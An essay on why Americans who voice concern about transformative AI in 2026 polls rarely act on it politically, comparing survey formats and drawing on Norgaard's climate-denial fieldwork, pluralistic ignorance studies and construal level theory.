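# Why people who expect transformative AI seldom act on it

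## What people say about advanced AI and what they do about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for which people use their intelligence, such as writing, programming and planning. *Transformative AI* is AI of any kind that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A program that could do most of the work in an economy, including inventing new technology, would qualify, but one that made every office worker a little faster probably would not. Some people who build and study AI think that it carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

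In polls from the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Americans said they were worried about advanced AI and wanted companies to slow down or meet safety rules. Much smaller shares put AI near the top of the issues on which they would vote. Social scientists have seen similar patterns with climate change and diet, and often call this the attitude–behavior gap. The first step with AI is to measure the gap, which takes more than subtracting one percentage from another.

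### Terms

*Acceptance* means agreeing that transformative AI is likely to come, whether or not one welcomes it. *Concern* means worrying about the harm AI might do. *Salience* is how much weight a person gives an issue relative to others, for example when voting. A person can have any one of these without the others, though it is natural to assume that someone who expects the technology will worry about it, and that someone who worries about it will give it weight.

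A programmer might be sure that AI will do most office work within ten years, look forward to it, and choose candidates by their tax policies. She has acceptance without concern or salience. Her brother thinks that building a machine smarter than people would be terrible, doubts that anyone will manage it, and chooses candidates by their views on abortion. He has only concern. Their neighbor thinks AI is an ordinary gadget and doesn't worry about it. But his town's school budget depends on the property tax from a proposed data center (a building full of the computers that run AI), so he will vote for whichever candidate promises to permit it. AI is highly salient to him, though he neither expects a transformation nor fears one.

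*Mobilization* is concern turning into political action such as voting on an issue, petitioning, organizing or protesting. *Normalization* is coming to treat something once alarming as an ordinary part of life. People who use a technology haven't necessarily normalized it, since many people use things that make them uneasy.

### What Americans told pollsters in September

Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, surveyed a national sample of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The best-known result, reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This includes 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned,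 and 11% were not concerned at all.

The words "could" and "potentially" set a low bar. A woman who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% can honestly say that it concerns her, as a 2% chance of her house burning down would. The 73% measures concern, but it is a poor measure of acceptance because it includes people like the brother, who dread something they do not expect. When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

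Support for rules was higher than concern. In the same poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, and 74% called it very important. Respondents also supported independent safety standards for AI companies, "even if it slows down AI development", by 86% to 9%. That result is more impressive because the question mentioned a drawback, which pollsters often leave out. But 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, against 34% who expected more good, and the first group may well see slower development as a benefit.

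The Quinnipiac University Poll gave respondents four options for the pace at which American AI companies could develop AI. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down, so 77% favored a slower pace than the present one.

The other September poll came from AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults interviewed on 24–28 September thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. A quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it too fast. About eight in ten adults thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought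 the same of protecting American workers.

The two polls found 77% and 64% in the same country and the same week. Sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a difference, and the wording is a more likely cause. AP-NORC asked people to judge the present speed, while Quinnipiac asked what companies ought to do. Quinnipiac's option of stopping also included a reason, the need to evaluate safety first, which makes an answer easier to pick. In both polls, most Americans wanted less haste, but a reader who sees one of these percentages in a headline should allow for the possibility that another pollster's wording would have moved it a dozen points up or down.

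Despite unease about AI, 21% of the AP-NORC sample had used it or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

### How much the issue weighs at election time

The November 2026 US congressional midterm elections gave pollsters a reason to ask what voters cared about most, and several included AI or data centers in their questions.

In a second AP-NORC poll, of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, EconoTimes reports. The economy was named by 85%, the cost of living by 84%, health care by 69% and the war with Iran by 64%. These five shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five issues. Respondents could name AI without dropping the economy, but about two thirds did not name it.

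*Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that, among the same respondents, about 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress. About 8 in 10 gave high priority to lowering the cost of living, and 7 in 10 to ending the war. AI laws ranked in the middle, tied with investigating the Trump administration and above ending military aid to Israel (3 in 10) and supporting the president's agenda (2 in 10).

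The longer-established issue rankings have the same subjects at the top. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports for the polling company Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. Gallup usually reads voters a list of issues and asks whether each is extremely important, very important, moderately important or not that important to their vote for Congress; Gallup (2018) shows this wording from an earlier midterm. In the October 2026 survey of registered voters, 47% rated the situation in Iran extremely important and 30% said the same of data center construction. The data center figure is an imperfect measure of concern about AI, since a voter can object to a data center because of an electricity bill. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, reports that 50% rated the economy extremely important, with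 the same share for health care.

*With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,917 registered voters by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. Between 28 September and 4 October, 84% said the economy was very important to their vote, compared with 73% for the future of democracy, 68% for healthcare, 62% for education, 59% for immigration and 57% for foreign policy.

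Far fewer people choose AI when they may give only one answer. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters had to choose one of 16 options, listed in random order, when asked "which would you say is the biggest issue facing the country today?" One percent chose artificial intelligence, and another 3% made it their second choice. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name in their own words the one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

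| Pollster and date (2026) | What respondents did | AI | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Named issues among the most important for their vote, with room for several | 35% | Economy, 85% | EconoTimes |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Rated high priorities for the next Congress | About 40% (new laws regulating AI) | Cost of living, about 80% | Sanders and Catalini |
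| Gallup, 1–19 October | Rated issues "extremely important" to their vote | 30% (data center construction) | Situation in Iran, 47% | EconoTimes |
| Pew, 6–12 July | Named one issue in their own words | Below 4% | Economy, 29% | Pew Research Center |
| Echelon Insights, June | Chose one issue from a list | 1% | Cost of living, 29% | Echelon Insights |

All of these polls sampled Americans, in a year when war had pushed up the price of fuel. Khatib cites official figures showing that energy prices in September were 20.4% higher than a year earlier. In a country with cheaper fuel and no war, other issues would be less pressing, and voters might rank AI higher even if they were no more worried about it. The American rankings are therefore no guide to the size of the gap between concern and priority in Britain or India. Measuring it there would require asking the same national sample about both.

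### Why 73% and 1% do not make a gap of 72 points

The gap between the 73% who fear for human survival and the 1% who call AI the country's biggest issue does not show that nearly everyone is in denial. The plainest reason is that respondents can be concerned about any number of issues but can name only one as the most important. Any number of issues can therefore score 73% on concern, while the shares for "most important issue" cannot add up to more than 100%. If a hundred voters were all very worried about AI but slightly more worried about rent, pollsters would correctly report 100% for AI when asking about concern and zero when asking for the most important issue.

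Even familiar issues can score much lower when people must choose one than when they rate each issue separately. In Pew's autumn survey, 68% of registered voters said healthcare was very important to their vote, but in July only 5% had named it as the one thing they wanted candidates to talk about. The corresponding figures were 59% and 7% for immigration, and 57% and 4% for foreign policy. The two questions were asked three months apart and differed in more than format. Still, a large gap between a rating and a single choice is normal and doesn't mean Americans are in denial about healthcare, so the gap for AI is not, by itself, a sign of anything peculiar to AI.

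The two questions also covered different periods. Echelon Insights asked about the biggest issue "today", while Quinnipiac asked about future systems. Someone who expects disaster in fifteen years but cannot pay for gasoline this week may answer both without contradiction.

Prompting may also raise the level of concern that polls report. Asking people how concerned they are about AI brings the subject up, and some may report concern out of politeness. An open question doesn't mention AI. But prompting can't fully explain the difference, because Echelon's printed list included artificial intelligence and almost no one picked it.

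Figures from a single poll can also be hard to compare. *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey from the last days before the vote. In it, 48% of registered voters said the cost of living was the top issue in deciding their vote, and 42% said that limiting the construction of data centers for AI was very important or the most important issue. These figures aren't directly comparable because voters could choose only one top issue but could rate several issues very important.

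How well informed congressional staff seem about the public depends on the format of the poll they are compared with. In the spring survey behind Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff picked the three issues they believed would matter most to voters. Of these staff, 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, and 6% picked AI or data centers. The 6% looks like a serious misreading of the public when compared with AP-NORC's 35%, but about right when compared with the 4% of voters who gave AI as a first or second choice in Echelon's poll.

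Issues are best compared within the same question format. AI still trails when the format is held fixed, 35% to 85% in AP-NORC's poll and 1% to 29% in Echelon's. The ranking of the top issues also seems to hold across formats. Napolitan News Service (2026), which polls voters with both lists and open questions, finds economic issues first in either format. However, how far behind AI appears to be depends on the format.

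In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of American adults were concerned about human survival, and in AP-NORC's October poll, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. If both samples describe the same public, roughly 38% to 65% of adults are concerned but don't count AI among their most important issues. The lower bound assumes that everyone in the 35% is also concerned (73 − 35 = 38), and the upper bound assumes that everyone outside the 35% is concerned.

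If we count only the 38% who are *very* concerned, the lower bound falls to 3%, less than the October poll's margin of error of 3.9 points. Nearly everyone with a strong fear of AI may therefore consider it when they vote, and the gap may consist of people who are only somewhat worried and behave accordingly. It is also possible that few of the very concerned consider AI when they vote. Totals from separate samples cannot show which is true, and whether there is a puzzle at all depends largely on the answer.

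### A ladder of action

An issue can be salient to someone who does nothing about it. The actions a worried person might take can be ranked roughly from least to most demanding: talking about AI with family or friends, signing a petition, voting on the issue, donating money, organizing (joining or running a campaign group) and protesting. The order is loose, and a retired engineer may donate to a campaign for years without ever discussing AI with his family. Voting on the issue is hard to rank. Going to the polls takes the same effort whatever issue a voter cares about, but letting AI decide the vote means giving up some say over prices or the war.

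Voting is also the only form of action on which the 2026 polls offer any evidence, and that evidence is partial. Most of the figures record how people rated issues before the election. For AI to change a vote, the candidates must differ on it and the voter must prefer one side's position. In September, 39% of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI well. The AP Voter Poll comes closer to measuring behavior because it covers about 80,000 people across all 50 states who took part in the election, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). PBS News reports that about 4 in 10 said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 voters for all other issues combined, so AI was the top concern of a minority at most, and probably of very few.

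The polls above give no figures for the other five rungs. Measuring talk would require asking people how often they discuss AI and with whom. Petitions, donations and protests can be counted in signatures, dollars and crowd sizes, but these counts are hard to convert into a share of the public. One petition may collect names from thirty countries, and the same two hundred people may turn up at every march. So the claim that few people act on their fears has decent support on voting, but the lack of percentages for the other rungs is not evidence that people are doing nothing there.

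### Five explanations

If a sizable group of people worry about advanced AI but do little about it, there are five possible explanations, some of which can be true together.

1. Socially organized denial, an idea from the sociologist Kari Norgaard, is the view that people know about the danger but share norms about what to notice, feel and discuss, and that these norms keep it out of daily life.
2. The psychological distance view is that advanced AI feels far off in time, in place, in the people it would affect or in likelihood, so that it loses out to troubles nearer at hand.
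3. On the fading attention view, public alarm about a new problem rises and then ebbs with the problem unsolved, while people get used to living with it.
4. The powerlessness view is that people are worried enough to act but see nothing they could do, alone or together, that would change the outcome.
5. The last view is that there is little failure to explain, because many people hold their opinions about AI loosely, have good reasons to put rent and health care first, and do act when AI affects them directly.

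## The view that communities keep troubling knowledge out of daily life

People who worry about AI and do nothing may be avoiding the subject, and those around them may make it easy to avoid. Kari Norgaard developed her idea of socially organized denial during a year in a Norwegian town whose residents knew about climate change but seldom acted on it. Her idea may also apply to Americans who fear AI, but that depends on how well it explains the town and whether a simpler account would explain the silence equally well.

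### Three kinds of denial

The British sociologist Stanley Cohen used the word "denial" for more than its everyday meaning of refusing to accept a fact. He studied how people under repressive regimes reconciled feeling that they should intervene with needing to protect their families. They kept themselves partly ignorant and exaggerated their own powerlessness, as YES! Magazine's *The Psychology of Climate-Change Denial* recounts.

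Norgaard's 2006 article *We Don't Really Want to Know* uses Cohen's division of denial into three kinds. *Literal denial* is claiming that something did not happen or is not true. Someone who insists that AI can't do real mathematics, after it has solved problems that stumped researchers for decades, is in literal denial. In *interpretive denial*, people accept the facts but give them a different meaning, often with a euphemism. Norgaard's example is military officials who call the killing of civilians "collateral damage." A company that replaces its translators with software and calls this "reimagining language careers" is doing the same thing.

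*Implicatory denial* is accepting a fact while setting aside what it implies for one's conduct or politics. Suppose a father agrees that AI will probably do most accounting before his daughter finishes college. He still pays for her accounting degree, never tells her what he expects, and has never asked a candidate for office what should happen to people like her. He would count as concerned in a poll, but more evidence about AI would not change what he does, because he already accepts the forecast.

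In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman accuses the political left of AI denial, by which he mostly means literal denial. He compares left-wing intellectuals with the conservatives who rejected climate science. One target is the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued in 2023 that AI is incapable of real thought. Bregman thinks skeptics have retreated from claiming that AI can only imitate to claiming that it can't reason, then that no serious business uses it, and then that the whole industry is a financial bubble. He responds by listing what AI has done since, including winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He is right that the early claims have held up poorly. But people who think AI can only imitate have no alarming expectation to act on, so their inaction isn't puzzling. It is harder to explain why people who already agree with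 Bregman about where AI is heading live as before.

### A warm winter in Bygdaby

Norgaard wanted to study people whose inaction couldn't be explained in the usual ways. In the United States, she reasoned, one could always say that inactive people didn't know the facts or thought them controversial, lacked time or money, or had no interest in politics. Norwegians were rich, well educated and politically active, had a generous welfare state, and read as many newspapers as any people in the world.

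From June 2000, Norgaard spent about a year in a rural community of about 14,000 people in western Norway, which she gave the pseudonym Bygdaby. She went to meetings, read the papers, watched the regional news, and noted topics that people did not bring up. The climate researcher Mike Hulme, a reviewer of her later book, quotes her remark that being an outsider made it easier to ask basic questions (Hulme, in *My 2011 ‘Climate Book of the Year’*). She also recorded interviews of one to two hours with 21 women and 25 men, among them farmers, students, retired shopkeepers and members of the Communist Party. She picked them for their knowledge, variety and ability to express themselves, so they are not a random sample of the town. The interviews covered life in Bygdaby and the main challenges facing the town, the country and the world. Many people did not mention global warming, and she asked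 them about the weather instead.

There was plenty to say about it that winter. October was 4°C warmer than the 30-year average, and November 5°C warmer. The first snow came about two months late. The ski resort opened on 26 December with a single run of artificial snow between bare slopes, after its owner had spent 17 million kroner (about $1.8 million) on snow-making equipment. The ice on the lake was too thin for fishing, and a woman who walked out on it fell through and drowned. A taxi driver told Norgaard that a shorter ski season hurt the hotels, shops and taxis as well as the people on the mountain.

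Residents connected the warm winter to climate change, though one warm winter does not prove that the climate is changing. They shook their heads over the weather and used the Norwegian word for climate change in small talk. Eirik, who worked for the county, linked the milder winters to greenhouse gases and to droughts in Africa. Lars, a local politician, wasn't sure that pollution was to blame but thought it foolish to take the chance. Norgaard met one man who said he was unconcerned and a couple of people who raised doubts, but nobody who dismissed the issue as insignificant. The national press also covered climate change regularly, and she counted 34 stories about it in Norway's three largest newspapers between November and January.

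Yet global warming did not come up at the strategy meetings Norgaard attended, even those of environmental groups. *Living in Denial*, the book that grew out of her fieldwork, reports that residents did not write letters to the editor about it, pressure politicians or cut down on fossil fuels.

### How people kept it out

Norgaard's explanation starts with *norms of attention*, which are shared habits about what is normal to think about. She took the idea from the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who argues that people learn from those around them what to ignore, and that the things they ignore then seem naturally irrelevant to them.

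Residents of Bygdaby paid most attention to the past and to places they thought of as home. The town was full of monuments, and residents wore traditional dress on important days and kept up their dialect. Norgaard found that it was more normal there to think about the community 200 years ago than 20 years ahead. Events in northern Norway felt close to residents, while events in Rome, about equally far away, did not. Taking climate change seriously requires picturing the future and distant places, so residents with these habits would seldom think about it.

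Other norms governed feeling and conversation. Residents expected each other to be optimistic, patriotic and in control of themselves. A customer in the ski shop could say that the winter was strange, and the owner could agree. But if the customer then said that their grandchildren would never ski there, and asked what the town meant to do about it, the conversation would no longer be small talk, and neither of them would know how to continue it.

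When the subject did arise, people had stock stories that made it less troubling. One was that the United States produced 25% of the world's greenhouse gases with 4% of its people, while Norway was a little country. Norgaard points out that emissions per person differed much less. The government said that Norwegian gas was cleaner than coal and Norwegian oil was cleaner than other countries' oil, so producing more of both would help the climate. She classes all of these stories as interpretive denial, so the town had at least two of Cohen's kinds of denial at once. That classification is too hasty in the case of gas. Burning gas does release less carbon dioxide than burning coal, but whether Norwegian gas reduces the world's emissions depends on whether it displaces coal or adds to the total, and an official who believed it displaced coal might have been mistaken without being in denial.

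### Fear, guilt, helplessness and oil

Norgaard thought the norms lasted because they spared people unpleasant feelings. *People want to protect themselves a little bit*, a second paper from the same fieldwork, names fear, guilt and helplessness. People feared partly for what sociologists call ontological security, the confidence that the world and one's place in it will carry on. Vigdis, a college-age woman, said climate change didn't enter her everyday life, but she was afraid when she sat down and thought about melting ice and floods. People felt guilty because they knew their comfortable lives were doing harm, which was awkward for those who thought of themselves as simple, humane and close to nature. As for helplessness, a mother named Marit thought many people told themselves they couldn't do anything about climate change anyway.

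Each of these feelings can be a reason to change the subject. Kjersti, a teacher at the agricultural school, described the result: "We live in one way and we think in another." Norgaard, in *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, calls this a *double reality*. She adapted the term from the psychiatrist Robert Lifton, who had written about the "double life" of people who know a nuclear war could kill them at any moment but carry on with their routines.

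Norgaard also argues that people avoided talking about climate change partly because of money. Norway tripled its oil and gas production in about ten years, and its carbon dioxide emissions rose by 20% between 1990 and 2001. If Norwegians had talked seriously about climate change, they would have had to talk about where their prosperity came from. She argues that by avoiding the subject, the people of Bygdaby helped make the country's oil policy seem acceptable.

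This is the weakest part of Norgaard's account. The silence may well have served Norway's economic interests, but that doesn't show that those interests caused it. Norgaard says the public response was meager in all Western nations, most of which don't depend on oil exports. Oil money may explain why Norwegians told the particular stories they did, but the silence itself may have a more general cause.

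Another doubt is that most of Norgaard's interviewees may have been only mildly worried about global warming and behaved accordingly. In national surveys, the share of Norwegians who said they were "very much worried" about it fell from 40% in 1989 to less than 10% in 2001. Norgaard treats the fall as part of what needs explaining, because the scientific evidence grew stronger over the same years. The 2026 AI polls also leave open the possibility that most people are only mildly worried about AI and behave accordingly.

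### The same account applied to AI

To apply the account to AI, one has to find people who benefit from silence, have feelings they would rather not have, and can't easily make certain remarks.

The owners and employees of AI companies benefit from AI, as do office workers who get home an hour earlier because a chatbot drafts their reports, and towns that collect taxes from a data center. But few Americans live off AI the way Norwegians lived off oil, and in September 2026 more Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do harm in their daily lives than said it would do good. People who see little benefit from AI have little reason to protect it by keeping quiet. If oil money mattered as much as Norgaard thinks, socially organized denial about AI should be strongest inside the AI industry.

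The available testimony from inside the industry fits this view. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune: "It was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried." It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, on why he took so long to heed the warnings. He said "I didn't want to think too much about it", and that it was hard for his ego to accept that decades of his work might be dangerous. His account, including the guilt, is close to what Norgaard heard in Bygdaby.

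Outside the industry, a mother may fear for her children's careers or lives, and a man who believes that AI companies are reckless may feel guilty about paying one of them every month. A commenter who agrees with Bregman's essay expresses helplessness, describing being "aware of what's coming, unable to move". But the same reader then asks what each person can actually do, which suggests that they aren't avoiding the subject. This kind of helplessness may be a realistic judgment about how little political influence people have.

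People can't voice some worries about AI in a group. When a manager at an insurance company introduces a new AI system at a staff meeting and asks for questions, employees can ask whether it will work with their old files. They wait until after the meeting to ask each other whether any of them will still work there in five years. At a family dinner, an uncle can complain about a chatbot that got his tax question wrong, and everyone will join in. If he says he doubts that his nephew will live to be forty, he spoils the evening, even if two other people at the table privately agree.

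Organizations also keep troubling knowledge out of their daily work. YES! Magazine's essayist once asked a senior campaigner at Amnesty International why the group's website didn't mention climate change. The campaigner agreed that it was important but said that Amnesty didn't really do environmental issues. A labor union or a children's charity could say the same of AI risk without anyone there denying that the risk is real.

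None of this evidence is ethnographic. The scenes in the office and at dinner are invented, and Clune and Bengio are unusual people whom a campaign group had reason to quote. PauseAI's page also seems to have been written soon after May 2023. By the autumn of 2026, 73% of Americans told a pollster they were concerned about human survival, so admitting to the worry has probably become less embarrassing. To do for AI what Norgaard did for climate change, a researcher would have to sit in on staff meetings and school board sessions, note where the subject fails to come up, and then ask the same people privately what they expect. A poll can't show where people avoid the subject, because the pollster has to raise it. The researcher would also have to allow for disagreement among experts, which mattered less in Norway because experts agree much more about global warming than about the danger from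 AI.

### Silence from misjudging other people

People may also keep quiet because they misjudge what others think. In *pluralistic ignorance*, most people hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. If all six members of a book club are worried about AI, and each thinks the other five would find the worry odd, nobody mentions it, and each takes the silence as confirmation. A sociologist observing the club would see much the same thing that Norgaard saw.

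The two accounts differ on what would end the silence. The book club's silence would end once members learned what the others think. In socially organized denial, people may all know that the others are worried and still prefer not to hear about it. A few remarks from Bygdaby fit denial better. Residents commented on the strange weather together, so they had daily evidence that their neighbors had noticed it. One environmentally active man told Norgaard that people knew about the problems but found them too sad to hear about.

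In *Climate of silence* (2016), the psychologists Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim tested pluralistic ignorance on students at Pennsylvania State University, where they worked. In a pilot, only 30% of 89 students realized that most students on campus were concerned about climate change. The first main study involved 305 students who did not doubt climate change themselves. They first picked the graph that they thought matched opinion among undergraduates. Six weeks later, they imagined working on a group project in the library when the conversation turned to the weather, and rated how likely they would be to discuss climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Students who thought that most others doubted climate change averaged −0.85, compared with −0.23 for students who correctly thought that most others were concerned. Those who thought the campus was disengaged or polarized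 did not differ reliably from the students who judged opinion correctly.

Both averages are below zero, so even the students who knew they were in the majority leaned toward saying nothing. Misjudging other people's opinions therefore explains only part of the students' silence.

In the second study, 194 students came to a classroom in groups and gave their opinions on climate change with electronic clickers. The experimenter then showed them a graph, supposedly of the class's answers, that had been chosen at random from two prepared graphs, one of a concerned class and one of an unconcerned class. The students were then told that they would soon discuss climate change in small groups. They were more willing to take part if the graph showed a class that agreed with them, and this was equally true of doubters and concerned students. It made no difference whether the experimenter said that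 concern was rising or falling. However, everyone in a session saw the same graph, so the comparison rests on a fairly small number of sessions and is less secure than one would expect with 194 students.

In both studies, students who expected disagreement also expected to look less competent, and this helped explain their reluctance, while expecting to seem unfriendly did not. The finding probably applies to AI, which is at least as technical a subject. PauseAI also lists the difficulty of the arguments as one reason people avoid them.

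Larger surveys have since measured how far people misjudge each other's views. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 American adults to estimate the percentage of the country that was worried about climate change and the percentage that supported each of four policies. They compared the answers with national polls from the same year that described the policies in the same words. Between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low, depending on the item. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, but both put support below half. Respondents were no more accurate about opinion in their own state.

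The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and how many of their compatriots they thought would do so. IZA's *Global Climate Change Survey* describes the nearly 130,000 interviews. According to the statistics website Our World in Data, people in every country underestimated how many others would give.

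| What people estimated | Actual share | Average estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans worried about climate change | 66% | 43% | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Americans for a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies | 67% | 37% | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Americans for wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Americans for a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% | Sparkman and colleagues |
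| People in 125 countries willing to give 1% of their income | 69% | 43% | Our World in Data |

Part of these gaps may reflect a general tendency, unrelated to climate change, to guess too low when a share is large and too high when it is small, as if hedging toward the middle. But hedging should only pull a guess for 66% down toward 50%, and the average guesses were well below that.

The "actual" figures may be somewhat inflated as well. People can tell an interviewer they would give up 1% of their income without having to do it. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* draws on list experiments in Germany and the United States, in which respondents report how many statements they agree with but not which ones, so they can admit to unpopular opinions. If some people hide their doubts from pollsters, the public is a little less wrong about each other's views than it appears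 from the table.

The better test is to correct the mistake and see what people do. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment in the United States, with about 8,000 adults according to ECONtribute's *Social Norms Influence Willingness To Protect the Climate* (2021). Respondents greatly underestimated how common climate-friendly behavior and norms were. Correcting them made them more willing to act against climate change and more supportive of climate policies. The effect was largest among people skeptical of global warming.

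A study in 11 countries was much less encouraging. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, by Sandra Geiger, Jana Köhler and colleagues (2025), reports that the 3,653 people surveyed underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers then showed some participants the real figures for their country, but this was largely ineffective. The exception was a slight rise in willingness to express an opinion, and the statistical range for that effect included zero.

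Geiger and colleagues point out that many earlier experiments, including the one with the clickers, used invented figures, which may have overstated the real consensus. These participants had less to learn, which may also matter. Most of the gaps that Sparkman and colleagues found in the United States were between 23 and 37 points.

Correcting people's misperceptions could even backfire. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, reports new surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States, who underestimated other people's support for climate action but overestimated what other people did about it. An accurate correction would therefore include a discouraging fact as well as an encouraging one. Andre and colleagues had found that Americans underestimated climate-friendly behavior too, so researchers don't yet agree on whether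 people overestimate or underestimate what others do.

Pluralistic ignorance about climate change is widespread. Correcting it seems to make people a little more willing to talk about the issue, but the effect on more demanding actions is uncertain.

An equivalent study of AI would measure, in one sample, whether people are concerned and what share of the country they think is concerned. Quinnipiac's 73% covers only the first. The closest measure of the second is the spring 2026 survey of senior congressional staff, but they were estimating voters' priorities, not their fears. If Americans guessed that only 30% of their compatriots feared for human survival, pluralistic ignorance would be enough to explain much of the silence in everyday conversation. If they guessed 70%, it would be a poor explanation, and Norgaard's would be more plausible.

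### One town, and a loaded word

Forty-six interviews in one Norwegian town cannot support a general theory of why the public does nothing, but popular versions of Norgaard's work generalize from them anyway. YES! Magazine's essay presents her findings as showing that most people have tacitly agreed that it is inappropriate to pay attention to climate change. The case does show that ignorance and poverty can't be the whole explanation for inaction, since the people of Bygdaby were informed and prosperous and still did nothing.

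Norgaard's study of the town can't show that norms were the cause, because she had no second town where people were just as worried but talked about it freely. She later did follow-up research in the United States, as she mentions in University of Sydney's *Implicatory denial* (2017), and some of her American students described the same split between what they knew and how they lived. Silence is common elsewhere too. Geiger and Swim cite a survey in which only a quarter of Americans said they regularly discussed climate change, and similar findings from Britain, but these findings don't show why people are silent.

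One way to test this view is to study people who regularly discuss the future of AI, as some circles of software engineers presumably do. If they vote and campaign on it no more than other people who are equally worried, then norms against talking can't be what holds the others back.

Many social scientists doubt that denial matters much to the outcome. Utne Reader's *At What Levels Is Denial Really Holding Us Back?* describes their view that little happens on climate change because countries compete instead of cooperating. Poorer nations want to grow faster, and richer ones want secure energy. On this view, a government would be reluctant to tax carbon while its rivals did not, even if its citizens were no longer in denial. The same could be true of a government that feared falling behind in AI.

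Implicatory denial means setting aside the implications that "conventionally follow" from a fact. The more serious problem is that someone has to decide what those implications are. A nurse who thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, but spends her evenings campaigning for a safer hospital, may have weighed the two and chosen. An analyst who cares most about AI can call that denial, just as one who cares most about hospitals can say the same of an AI campaigner. Bregman's essay shows how easily the word "denial" can be applied too broadly. After accusing skeptics of denying what AI can do, he describes opposition to new data centers as "the left's version of climate denial". But people who want to stop construction because they think AI is dangerous are acting on what they believe, even though they have drawn a different conclusion from his.

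Norgaard concedes that she can't prove that denial kept the people of Bygdaby from acting. But denial and ordinary priorities should lead to different behavior. A person who has simply put rent first can discuss AI calmly and explain why it comes second, while someone in denial should change the subject, avoid news she would otherwise follow, or admit when pressed that she ought to be doing more. Norgaard has some evidence of this kind. One man held his hands in front of his eyes as he told her that people want to protect themselves a bit, which suggests denial more than a low priority. Bengio's admission that he didn't want to think about the danger is similar evidence. For most of the 73%, nobody can tell from a poll whether they are avoiding the subject or have decided that other things matter more.

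## The view that advanced AI feels too distant

People can also neglect a danger because it feels too distant to think about, even if they aren't avoiding the subject and haven't decided that other things matter more. A man who tests his smoke alarm every month may never have wondered whether the river at the end of his street will flood in 2060. If advanced AI feels as distant to him as that flood, he can sincerely tell a pollster that it worries him and then forget about it until he is asked again.

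Psychological distance can explain inaction only if advanced AI feels distant and people would do more if it felt closer. Climate researchers have studied the same two claims about climate change for years, and two political scientists have run an experiment on AI.

### Distance and abstract thinking

*Construal level theory* is the theory that people think about distant things more abstractly and near things more concretely. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, the psychologists who developed it, describe four kinds of distance from oneself, here and now, in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). An event can be distant in time (next year instead of tomorrow), in space (another continent instead of this street), socially (affecting a stranger instead of a sister) or in likelihood (possible instead of certain). According to the theory, all four have the same effect on thinking.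 For example, a couple who plan to move to another city next year talk about a better life, but in the week of the move they talk about boxes and where to park the van.

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment that Liberman and Trope published in 1998. The 32 participants imagined doing 19 everyday activities, either tomorrow or next year, and chose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock", which is how one does it, and "securing the house", which is why. The next-year group chose more of the abstract "why" descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations. At that size, the average person in the next-year group would choose more of them than about 82% of the tomorrow group. But with only 32 people, the estimate was very rough, and the true effect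 could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.18 to 1.66 standard deviations.

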